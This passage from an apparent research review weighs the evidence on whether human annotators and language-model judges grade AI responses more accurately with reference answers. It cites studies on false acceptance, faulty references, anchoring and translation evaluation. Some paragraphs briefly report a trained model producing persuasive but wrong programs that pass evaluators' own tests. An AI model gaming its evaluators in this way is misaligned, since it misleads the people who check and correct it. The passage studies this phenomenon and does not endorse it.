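If unaided annotators rejected correct responses as often as they accepted wrong ones, their scores would be unreliable but not necessarily too high. Partial checking and confident writing both suggest that accepting wrong responses should be the more common error. But unaided annotators can also reject correct responses, and the evidence shows that these errors matter.

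A poor overall impression can lead annotators to mark accurate responses as wrong. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses that the models had written for a different prompt. The facts in these responses were no less accurate than usual, and the instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Annotators still marked them as factually wrong more often than other responses. They could also mark a correct answer as wrong because it is short, hesitant or badly organised.

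The figures from Wen and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs and how often they rejected correct ones. The overall error rate is a weighted average of these two rates, so when it is higher than the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate must be higher still. This was the case before training in the programming task (31.3% overall error, 29.6% false acceptance) and in the reading task with ratings of similar arguments (42.9% and 41.0%). In those two cases, evaluators seem to have been at least as likely to reject a correct output as to accept a wrong one.

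After training, the overall share was lower than the false acceptance rate in all three rows, so false acceptance had become the more likely error. This comparison is approximate because the researchers calculated the false acceptance rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They also counted evaluators who were exactly 50% confident as rejecting the output, which makes false rejection look more common than if they had counted them as accepting it.

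Unaided people, then, lean towards acceptance when the responses are persuasive, not in every grading task. Steyvers and colleagues found the same tendency with multiple-choice questions, where participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Chatbots trained to please users are likely to produce persuasive responses, so annotators without a reference should score them too high on average. The 9.79% difference in the Fudan experiment is in that direction.

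### Expertise and time

The results of these studies may be due more to poor working conditions than to missing reference answers. Organisers could hire experts instead of crowd workers, allow more time, and let annotators search the web, run the code or read a critique by another model. If these measures worked as well as a reference answer, annotators could grade accurately without one.

Expertise helps annotators find errors. In responses without a style instruction, Hosking and colleagues found almost five times as many factual errors as their crowd workers did. The researchers presumably also spent more time on each response, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from their expertise.

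Annotators can know a subject without knowing every fact in it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers to assess ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. The programmers overlooked 39% of the incorrect answers. Six blamed a lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between knowing the topic and overlooking errors. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation, and the 39% figure could be off by more than ten percentage points in either direction.

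*DeepFact* (2026) tested specialists on harder material, asking people with PhD-level knowledge to verify claims from long research reports written by AI systems. A quarter of the claims in each batch were hidden test items whose truth the researchers already knew. Four out of five test claims were false, which the researchers made by inserting realistic errors into genuine sentences. An annotator who accepted everything would get only 20% of the test items right, so the test is particularly sensitive to false acceptance. The researchers conclude that expert verification is unreliable without assistance. The specialists checked many demanding claims in a row, as annotators usually do, and might have done better on a single claim.

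Extra time can be very effective if annotators use it to work out the answer. The reading questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment show this. The answers that the researchers treated as true came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so when people with a three-minute limit do badly, they are in effect being measured against a reference answer from readers who had more time.

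Spending more time on the same weak method helps less. The programming evaluators used over nine of their ten minutes and still accepted almost half of the wrong programs after training. On longer tasks, the professionals in *GDPval* often disagreed even after spending an hour on a comparison, although some of their disagreements may have been about quality rather than correctness.

### Searching the web and running the code

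Hosking and colleagues told annotators to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Their crowd workers therefore marked few errors even though they were able to search. The researchers do not report how many searched, but at under three minutes per pair, few can have done so thoroughly. Letting annotators search is a poor substitute for giving them a reference answer if they are paid by the task, because every search lowers their hourly earnings.

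The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study were more diligent. Seven of the 12 searched for unfamiliar terms and read documentation. All of them copied code from at least one answer and tested it. They also had a human-written answer to the same question beside ChatGPT's, and four of them compared the two. They still overlooked 39% of the incorrect answers, so having a good answer in view is evidently not enough. A reference answer also needs to be labelled as the one to rely on. Otherwise, the annotator has two answers to assess and may prefer the wrong one. The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were incorrect.

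Seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had made them believe an incorrect answer. The researchers observed that people often failed to spot the error when an answer was hard to verify, for example because checking it required running it in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

An annotator can run a program to see what it does with a particular input, but also has to know what it should do. Wen and colleagues' trained model often produced wrong programs that passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the model's program before training was wrong and failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. After training, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

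The trained model's code was also harder to read. It had fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of following the logic. These programs would have failed the benchmark's tests, which serve as the reference answer here.

### Written critiques

Another model could read the response first and point out its errors. Wen and colleagues list such critiques as one way to use models to help evaluators. Others include debates between models, generated test cases and splitting a task into smaller parts. They note that most of this research had not tested whether the methods help people find subtle, misleading errors.

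Even an accurate objection can fail to correct readers if they don't recognise it as an objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines what happens when a user presents a language model with a false statement. English, German and Chinese speakers rated a statement's accuracy from 1 to 5, read a model's response to it and then rated the statement again. The study focused on responses that objected indirectly or mixed the objection with agreement. Most forms of objection did not reliably make clear to participants that the statement was inaccurate.

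Those participants were not working as graders. To disguise the purpose of the study, the researchers asked them to list search terms they would use after reading the response. An annotator who is told that a text is a critique would probably pay more attention to its objections, and the organisers could instruct the model to state each error directly. The study is still a reason to test critiques on real annotators before relying on them.

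Steyvers and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a much simpler aid. They simulated a model whose explanations express uncertainty when its internal confidence is low and certainty when it is high, by keeping only participants' ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. Participants were then better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although they were no better at choosing the right answer themselves. This matters less for grading, where noticing that an answer is probably wrong is often enough. The aid fails when the model is confident and wrong, and the grades of annotators who follow it closely largely reflect the model's confidence in its own answers.

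### How much a reference answer adds

These studies show that the scores of unaided annotators can be far from the truth, but they don't directly measure how much a reference answer would have helped, because none of them gave one to a random half of its annotators. For questions with short, determinate answers, a correct reference would probably make the scores more accurate, because annotators could simply compare the response with it instead of doing a difficult search.

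The inference is weaker for long answers. In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), annotators with relevant knowledge compared paragraph-length answers against a reference. They extracted the key information from the reference, looked for matching statements in each response and chose the response that covered more of it. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and the annotators agreed with a kappa of about 0.65. When three people with doctorates repeated the task, their verdicts matched the earlier ones 83% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese. The researchers had deliberately chosen responses of similar quality, so easier pairs would have produced more agreement. Even so, a reference evidently leaves considerable room for judgement when answers are a paragraph long.

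For short answers, the better working conditions help mainly when they lead annotators to the correct answer, and the annotators have then produced a reference answer themselves. This is accurate but slow. In the main run of the Fudan experiment, three people rated the responses of 12 models, so each question had 36 sets of scores. If finding the answer to a question took five minutes, finding it separately for each set would take three hours. An annotator could save time by reusing the answer for the next model's response, but would then be grading with a reference. The organisers can look the answer up once and give it to everyone, although any mistake they make can then affect all 36 sets.

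## How a reference answer can mislead the annotator

An annotator who grades with a reference answer depends on whoever wrote it. If the reference is faulty, the score can be less accurate than one given without it, and the third premise fails. Some of the 9.79% difference in the Fudan experiment could then come from annotators marking down correct responses because of faulty references.

A reference answer can be wrong or leave out other correct answers. Even when it is right, annotators may focus on wording and miss that a response means the same thing. These problems mostly lower scores. A reference that gives only the final result can raise them instead, because an annotator who sees that a response reaches the right result may not notice that its reasoning is wrong.

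### References that leave out correct answers

Suppose a question asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, the reference answer is 13, and a model responds with 17. Both answers are correct. An annotator without the reference would probably recognise 17 as a prime and give it three stars for accuracy. An annotator who treats 13 as the only acceptable answer would give it one star, a score shift of two stars caused entirely by a false rejection.

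*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) includes an analysis in which a language model was given reference answers and marked 624 responses to short factual questions as right or wrong. Checked against labels from human annotators, the model had accepted 5 wrong responses and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

Together, these errors reduced the number of accepted responses by 61, or 9.8% of the total. The similarity to the Fudan figure is a coincidence, but false rejections alone can lower scores by about that much.

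Feng and colleagues looked at 26 responses that reference-based labels counted as incorrect but their own annotators judged correct. The references seem to have caused most of the disagreement. Language models given only the references scored these responses 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while models given facts retrieved for the question scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

People make similar errors when they grade against reference answers. Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, a dataset in which people had already judged whether each answer agreed with the references. Two new annotators looked up the facts for 400 of these answers without seeing the references. After weighting the results to represent the whole sample, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

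The effect on a model's overall score depends on how many answers the graders accept. If they accepted 80%, which is plausible for a good model, correcting the false rejections would add about 6 percentage points (30% of 20%), and correcting the false acceptances would subtract about 3 (4% of 80%). The original score would be only about 3 points too low, even though the graders were wrong far more often when they rejected an answer than when they accepted one.

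Some of these corrections are debatable. One question is where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The references name Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the response was "Melbourne". The new annotators accepted it, but an organiser who wanted the suburb could reasonably reject it.

The obvious remedy is to give annotators several reference answers. A list of 11, 13, 17 and 19 would solve the problem with the primes. Listing every acceptable answer to an open-ended question is harder. The datasets that Feng and colleagues used already had lists, but the references for Dame Edna's home were "Moonee Ponds" and "Moonee Ponds, Victoria", two names for the same place.

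Using several references has also had mixed results in machine translation. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) examines BLEU, an automatic measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Using several references in the standard way did not bring BLEU closer to human judgements of high-quality translations, but another way of using them was more effective. Because this was a test of software, it does not show how much a longer list of references would help human annotators.

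Another option is to rewrite the question so that only one answer is correct, as Wei and colleagues did with their factual questions. For example, "What is the smallest prime greater than 12?" has only one correct answer, 13. This works well for new questions, but rewriting an existing question changes what it tests.

Feng and colleagues tested a third approach, in which the grader accepts answers that match a reference and otherwise consults a short note based on Wikipedia. This grader deducted an average of 0.08 points out of 1 from correct answers, compared with 0.20 for a model that marked answers right or wrong from the references alone, but it gave wrong answers slightly more credit (0.07 compared with 0.03). The references-only model was still more accurate on answers that EVOUNA had marked correct, so the note is mainly useful when the references are incomplete or out of date.

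Human annotators could also look up only the responses that differ from the reference. This would take far less time than looking up every response, but Feng and colleagues tested the method only with language models.

### References that are wrong

Another question in the same study asks for the largest city in Ohio. The references give Cleveland, but the largest city is now Columbus. An annotator who follows the references will reject "Columbus" and accept "Cleveland".

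A wrong reference answer can lead an annotator to reject a correct response or accept a wrong one. It leads to false acceptance only when the response contains the same mistake, so if models usually answer correctly, most of the errors will be false rejections. The balance could be different when the reference is outdated, because a model trained on old texts may give the same outdated answer.

Faulty references are common enough to matter, even in widely used benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six sets of physics questions. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the human translations used as references at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where annotators also mark errors in the references.

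| Material | Faults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 11 of 52 audited reference lists partly wrong, 3 more unresolved | Feng and colleagues |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate physics) | At least 18 of 100 questions with a faulty question or answer | Ansari and colleagues |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of condensed matter) | 29 of 50 questions needed repair, 1 more excluded | Ansari and colleagues |
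| WMT reference translations, 2022 to 2024 | 19% to 87% of segments with at least one marked error, depending on the language pair | Kim and colleagues |

These figures are far higher than the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated for their carefully checked questions, but they measure different things. A translation error can be trivial. The physics figures include ambiguous questions and questions that left out a necessary assumption, as well as wrong answers. For UGPhysics, the physicists examined only the 22 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so the other 78 may contain more faults.

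Organisers can have experts verify the answer key before anyone uses it. To measure the effect, Ansari and colleagues graded models before and after repairs to the questions and answers. On CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same automated grading procedure. Clearer questions account for part of the rise, but an annotator who had trusted the original key would probably still have rejected many correct responses.

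The results for UGPhysics and three other benchmarks are less reliable as estimates of the models' true scores because the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed, and the researchers then removed the faulty ones. Removing failed questions tends to raise a model's score whether or not the questions are faulty. Questions where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key would have stayed in the set.

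Verifying reference answers also takes a lot of expert time. This audit took dozens of physicists, each working on problems in their own field, and they reviewed only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark. It would take less time to let annotators report any reference they think is wrong, so that experts need to check only those cases. A report from one annotator who knows the right answer could get the reference corrected for everyone else.

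None of these researchers tested such a system with human annotators, but Feng and colleagues' results suggest how it could go wrong. Some of their language-model graders could answer "cannot judge" instead of giving a score, and between 79% and 89% of the responses they marked this way were correct. If organisers dropped every response with a disputed reference, they could lose a disproportionate number of correct ones and underestimate the model. They need to settle the disputes and grade those responses again. Annotators also need to be able to disagree with a reference without risking their pay, which the onsite annotators in the Fudan experiment could not do.

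### Matching the text instead of judging the answer

A reference can be complete and correct and still lead to a wrong score if the annotator compares only the wording. Ansari and colleagues give an example from PHYBench, a set of physics problems, that asks for the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth on top, all of weight *P*. The reference answer is √6*P*/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but the benchmark's grading program gave it no credit.

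A physicist would probably notice that the expressions are equal, while an annotator in a hurry might see different symbols and reject the response. Substituting a number makes the expressions easier to compare. If *P* is 18, both come to about 2.45. One such test doesn't prove that they are always equal, but it would at least make the annotator hesitate before rejecting the response.

An annotator who has a sample solution to a coding task may mark down a program because it uses a different method. Program tests ignore the method but miss some errors, so using them instead may reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances. No study discussed here has compared annotators who had tests with annotators who had a sample solution.

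Anchoring can lead even careful annotators to follow a reference too closely. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) found such anchoring in an experiment on grammar, reported in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Five students at MIT, all with months of practice, labelled the words in 360 sentences by part of speech and by their relation to other words. For each sentence, one student labelled the words from scratch and another corrected those labels. Two other students corrected labels from two different automatic parsers, which are programs that analyse grammar.

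The students did not know where the labels they were correcting had come from, and the researchers made them explicitly approve or change every label so that they would not pass over errors. The parsers' labels still influenced them. One parser's labels agreed with those that people had produced from scratch on 82.3% of the words, but with the corrected version of its own output on 89.2%.

The fifth student ranked the versions without knowing their source. Where the versions differed, this student preferred the human one to the corrected parser output 57% to 64% of the time, depending on the parser and the type of label. The figure rose to between 74% and 85% where a student had approved a label that only one of the parsers had produced. Many of the labels the students had let stand were therefore probably mistakes.

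The experiment shows that anchoring can affect trained annotators, but it is weaker evidence against reference answers than it may seem, because the students were looking at the output of the system under evaluation. An annotator without a reference is in much the same position. The model's response is the only answer they see, and anchoring on it makes the system look better than it is. An annotator with a reference sees two answers and could anchor on either, although the instructions favour the reference.

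To limit anchoring, annotators could write down their own answer or a provisional score before they see the reference, then explain any change they make after seeing it. Berzak and colleagues' results support working from scratch, but they did not test this procedure for grading. It would take longer, and annotators might stick to their first score. But it would give organisers each annotator's scores with and without the reference, and the explanations would help them find faulty references.

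### The dispute over human graders in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have debated since 2016 whether references bias human annotators. In many of their evaluations, annotators compare a machine translation with a human reference translation in the same language, so they don't need to understand the original. But they may penalise a good translation because it differs from the reference.

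Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference affects the scores annotators give machine translations. They divided 20 English speakers into four groups of five. All four groups rated the same English machine translations of 100 Chinese sentences, but each group had a different professional translation as its reference. The annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed. The group averages were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74.

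One group of annotators, whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control", gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average score of 3.4. Another group, whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself", gave the same translation an average of 2.0. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias annotators and recommended comparing translations with the original text instead. They had chosen sentences whose machine translations resembled some references much more than others, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary sentences.

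Their main evidence was that annotators agreed more when they had the same reference (a kappa of 0.197) than when they had different ones (0.163). Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found errors in how the earlier researchers calculated the uncertainty of these figures, including drawing too few random samples and making the confidence intervals too narrow. The corrected intervals overlapped, and Ma and colleagues concluded that the data showed no evidence of bias.

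Ma and colleagues also argued that the references need not have caused the differences between the group averages. Individual annotators vary in strictness, and even within one group their average scores differed by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 points between the highest and lowest group averages.

This argument is incomplete because averages of five people vary less than individuals do. The ranges within the four groups, from 0.55 to 0.97, suggest a standard deviation of about 0.33 points between annotators with the same reference, so the average of five would have a standard error of about 0.15. If the references made no difference, the four group averages would typically span about 0.3 points, and a span of 0.76 would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred such experiments. This rough calculation assumes that the stricter annotators did not end up in the same group for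 some other reason. It still suggests that Fomicheva and Specia were right about the average scores, even though their statistics on agreement were wrong.

In a new experiment, Ma and colleagues had professional translators correct the 100 machine translations, as well as 70 translations from English into Spanish, without seeing the references. Crowd workers then scored each machine translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its corrected version. The corrected version differs from the machine translation only where the translator saw something to fix, so scoring against it shouldn't penalise harmless differences in wording.

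The two sets of scores agreed closely, with correlations of 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. BLEU scores, which are known to depend heavily on the reference, correlated at only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions. Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence of reference bias in human grading.

Two translations that clearly departed from the pattern illustrate faults described above. One scored poorly against the ordinary reference because that reference contained a mistake. The other translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo", while the reference had "un hombre sincero". The researchers considered both Spanish phrases correct, although their meanings differ.

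The new experiment is good evidence that a reference rarely changes which translations are rated best. It can't show whether references lower scores in general, because the researchers standardised the scores before comparing them. If ordinary references had lowered every translation's score by ten points, the correlations would have been the same. The experiment therefore doesn't settle the third premise, which is about such a general shift. The two studies are compatible, since the choice of reference could affect average scores without much changing the ranking of the translations.

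*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) avoids this problem by having annotators compare translations with the original instead of a reference, which requires bilingual annotators. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the scores professional translators gave systems with and without seeing references. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) still lists the choice between the two methods as unresolved.

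A human reference is more likely to mislead annotators as machine translations improve. Kim and colleagues found that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs at WMT in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs they examined from 2024. An annotator who treats a lower-ranked reference as perfect may take points off a machine translation where it improves on the reference.

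Questions with short answers leave less room for this kind of bias. An annotator comparing 72 with 70.4 doesn't have to decide whether the difference is stylistic. The findings from translation are more relevant to paragraph-long answers, where many wordings can be equally good.

### References that give only the final result

The faults described so far mostly make scores too low, but a reference that contains only the final result can make them too high. Suppose the question asks for the area of a circle with a diameter of 4, and the reference answer is 4π. A model responds that the radius is 4 and that the area is π times the radius, which gives 4π. The correct radius is 2, and the area is π × 2², which is also 4π. The response therefore matches the reference even though it uses the diameter as the radius and doesn't square it.

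An annotator without the reference answer has to follow the calculation and could notice either error, but one who sees "4π" in both the response and the reference answer may stop reading and award full marks for logical coherence as well as accuracy. The score shift would then be negative, because the reference answer would have inflated the score.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the score should measure. If the organisers want to know only how often the model gets the right result, the response deserves full credit for accuracy. If they want to know whether the model can calculate areas, the score is misleading, because the same method would give the wrong result for almost any other circle.

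Language models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning often enough for this to matter. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual check of correct answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, which found wrong or incomplete reasoning in an estimated 8% of them. The share ranged from under 5% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest. It was also about 30% on problems the model had solved only once in 256 attempts, where a lucky answer is more likely.

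Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step and found flawed solutions with correct final answers across different models and problem sets. The flaws included missing steps, misapplied theorems and calculation errors, which other errors can cancel out. The annotators were allowed to ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer.

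Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) give a larger estimate in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They looked for solutions in which a model reached the correct answer by guessing, searching or another shortcut instead of deriving it. These solutions made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct, depending on the model. Their share rose from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts.

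These shortcuts are not always errors. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model did not use the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right. An annotator might be right to give this solution full marks.

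The percentages also depend on an automated detector. Ren and colleagues compared it with expert labels for 300 solutions and found that it caught 61% of the shortcuts, so they describe their figures as lower bounds. However, the published rates imply that experts judged about a third of the flagged solutions sound, so the true percentages could also be lower than reported.

These studies show that responses with correct final answers can contain errors that annotators could miss, but none shows that a reference answer makes annotators stop reading. People who knew that the final answers were correct still found the flaws when their job was to look for them, which suggests that instructions can counteract the effect. In the Fudan experiment, scores were lower on average with the reference answers, so any increases due to missed errors must have been outweighed by decreases.

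One remedy is to score the result and the reasoning separately, as LLMEval did for objective questions in its second round. Ren and colleagues went further and hid both the reference answer and the verdict on the final result from the detector that assessed the reasoning. Organisers could do the same with two groups of annotators, one to check results against the reference answer and the other to check the reasoning without it. Nobody in these studies tested whether this makes human annotators more accurate.

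Organisers could also supply a full worked solution. For the circle, a first line giving the radius as 2 would make the model's mistake easy to see. But a problem can have several valid solutions, and an annotator who expects the response to follow the supplied one may reject a response that uses another.

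## What happens when the grader is a language model

It is unclear how much of the 9.79% difference in the Fudan experiment came from the missing reference answers. The effect of reference answers is easier to test with LLM judges, because researchers can have the same model grade the same responses twice, with prompts that differ only in whether they contain the reference answer. The model has no memory of the first round, so it can't repeat its earlier scores to stay consistent, and it doesn't get tired.

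A language model's scores can vary by chance. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 12 judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, at a setting that adds randomness to the output. Even the most consistent judges gave a response its most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Averaging over many responses, or taking the majority of several verdicts on each one, reduces this noise.

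Judges have had reference answers for some tasks since at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. Its grading procedure gives the judge a reference answer by default for mathematics and reasoning questions, but not for open-ended tasks such as writing a travel blog post. GPT-4 wrote the references. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

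### Solving a question and grading answers to it

Krumdick and colleagues corrected those 40 references and added 160 new questions about business and finance. Financial professionals wrote the new questions and full worked answers, which took about an hour per question, including checks. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three experts graded each of the 1,200 responses, failing any that contained an error. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

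Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. Because the experts had also graded the judges' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge could solve. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts (kappa) when they had to pick the correct response from a pair in which only one was correct.

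| Judge | Solved question: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Failed question: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .78 | .86 | .92 | .30 | .16 | .83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .79 | .86 | .93 | .39 | .35 | .92 |
| Phi 4 | .67 | .88 | .91 | −.08 | −.08 | .75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .65 | .69 | .78 | .21 | .14 | .63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | .31 | .53 | .77 | .13 | .02 | .56 |

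Without a reference, every judge agreed with the experts far less on questions it had failed to solve, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. Providing a human-written answer closed most of this gap. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o could without one.

A judge's own answer helps it grade when that answer is right, but mostly makes its grading worse when the answer is wrong. If the judge has calculated 72 and the correct response is 70.4, the comparison counts against the correct response. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends having judges answer the question first. In its tests, this raised the correlation between how well models solved questions and how well they graded them by 0.35 on average. That makes it easier to choose a judge, because a model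 that solves more of the questions will probably grade them better. Answering first doesn't help with the questions that the judge gets wrong.

The experts in Krumdick and colleagues' study graded with the same human-written references as the judges, which could have raised agreement between them even where a reference was wrong. The researchers repeated the test with answers that GPT-4o had written and experts had confirmed as correct. On the questions that had such answers, average agreement in single grading was .46 without a reference, .61 with GPT-4o's answers and .69 with the human-written ones, so most of the benefit remained when the references came from a different source.

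### Whether harder questions explain the difference

Questions that a judge fails to solve are likely to be harder in general, and the responses to them are more often wrong. Either difference could lower the judge's agreement with the experts even if its ability to solve the question had no effect on its grading.

Lin and colleagues had 11 judges grade answers from three weaker models without a reference. On MMLU Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B's grades had an F1 score of 89% on questions it had answered correctly itself and 33% on those it had not. F1 combines the share of accepted responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that the judge accepts.

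F1 also depends on the share of responses that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones. If 80 out of 100 responses are correct, it accepts 72 correct and 8 wrong ones, for an F1 score of 90%. If only 20 are correct, it accepts 18 correct and 32 wrong ones, and its F1 score falls to 51% even though its acceptance rates haven't changed.

Lin and colleagues found that most judges graded correct responses more accurately than wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question. The response's correctness mattered more than the judge's ability to solve the question, and the researchers concluded that solving and grading are only weakly correlated. This seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues, but their pairs always contain one correct and one wrong response, so the mix of responses cannot explain why GPT-4o's agreement was .78 on one group of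 questions and .30 on the other. The wrong responses to hard questions may have been harder to recognise as wrong, though.

Neither problem affects the comparison that matters most for the second premise. GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it had failed rose from .30 to .83 when the reference changed. The questions, the responses and the judge all stayed the same, so the change in reference must have caused the improvement.

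*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) found the same on olympiad mathematics, which the models of the time mostly could not solve. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and several language models compared the same pairs with and without the full reference solution. With the reference solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71. Weaker models given the solutions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, outperformed every model without them.

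Much of the benefit probably came from knowing the correct final answer, since a program that compared only the final answers reached a correlation of 0.60. The program had to declare a tie when both solutions were wrong, while a judge with the full solution could tell which one got further. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models with a reference graded accurately even on questions they had answered wrongly.

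### How many wrong answers judges accept without a reference

Low agreement could mean that unaided judges accept too many wrong responses or reject too many correct ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) gives both error rates. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells. The researchers calculated the correct results from data, so they knew without human grading that 20.4% were correct.

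| Judge | Answer key | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | All answers graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shown | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Hidden | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Shown | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |

All three premises hold here for LLM judges. Qwen3-8B's score was higher without the key, only the key changed, and the score with the key was closer to the truth. Without the key, the score was 41.7 percentage points too high. This exceeds the 29.6-point difference between the two scores because the judge scored too high even with the key.

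The two judges failed in different ways. Qwen3-8B was clearly biased towards accepting answers. Qwen3-14B was hardly better than a coin toss, which would have passed half of the answers. Its score was too high mainly because four out of five answers were wrong, so it had many more chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. If most of the answers had been correct, the same error rates would have produced too low a score.

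A third judge was much better without the key, accepting only 11.1% of the wrong answers. It graded 23.0% of all answers as correct, close to the true 20.4%, although it rejected almost a third of the correct ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so an accurate average score does not mean the individual grades are accurate.

Lin and colleagues measured inflation on tasks where more of the answers were correct. All 11 of their judges marked too many answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. The excess was 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 11 to 22 on MMLU Pro. It was highest, at 23 to 36 points, on creative writing tasks from MT-Bench, but the "correct" answers there came from people's preferences, so those figures are weak evidence about factual errors.

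Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first measured how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference answer appeared in the prompt. Without the reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts mostly matched human ones on a subset of the answers.

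The 85% figure is the most extreme result, so the usual effect must be smaller. If the changed grades in that setting were also correct, the judge had graded most of the answers wrongly without references, which is worse than guessing. This could happen if the judge accepted nearly every answer from a model that was nearly always wrong. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing grades with and without references on a sample before relying on a judge without them.

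*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a similar tendency in a test with 366 faulty Python programs. Fourteen models judged feedback that language models had written on the programs. Most accepted nearly all of the correct feedback, but also much of the wrong feedback. A high Elo rating did not predict how well a model rejected wrong feedback, so organisers can't simply pick the most popular chatbot as their judge.

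Girrbach and colleagues had language models rate a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. Some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50% of the pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 43%.

The researchers suggest that judges without a reference are generous because most responses look good on their own. Their experiment had no condition with references, so it doesn't test this. A rejected response may also be entirely correct but less helpful or less well written, so 7 out of 10 could be a fair rating. The results are better evidence that such ratings distinguish poorly between responses than that they are inflated.

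### Judges with a wrong reference

Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges references that people had edited to contain a mistake while keeping the style of the originals. These judges often rejected correct responses, and their average agreement with the experts fell to .21, from .46 without a reference. With a reference taken from a different question, agreement was .50. Judges can apparently disregard an irrelevant reference but are misled by one that looks right and is slightly wrong.

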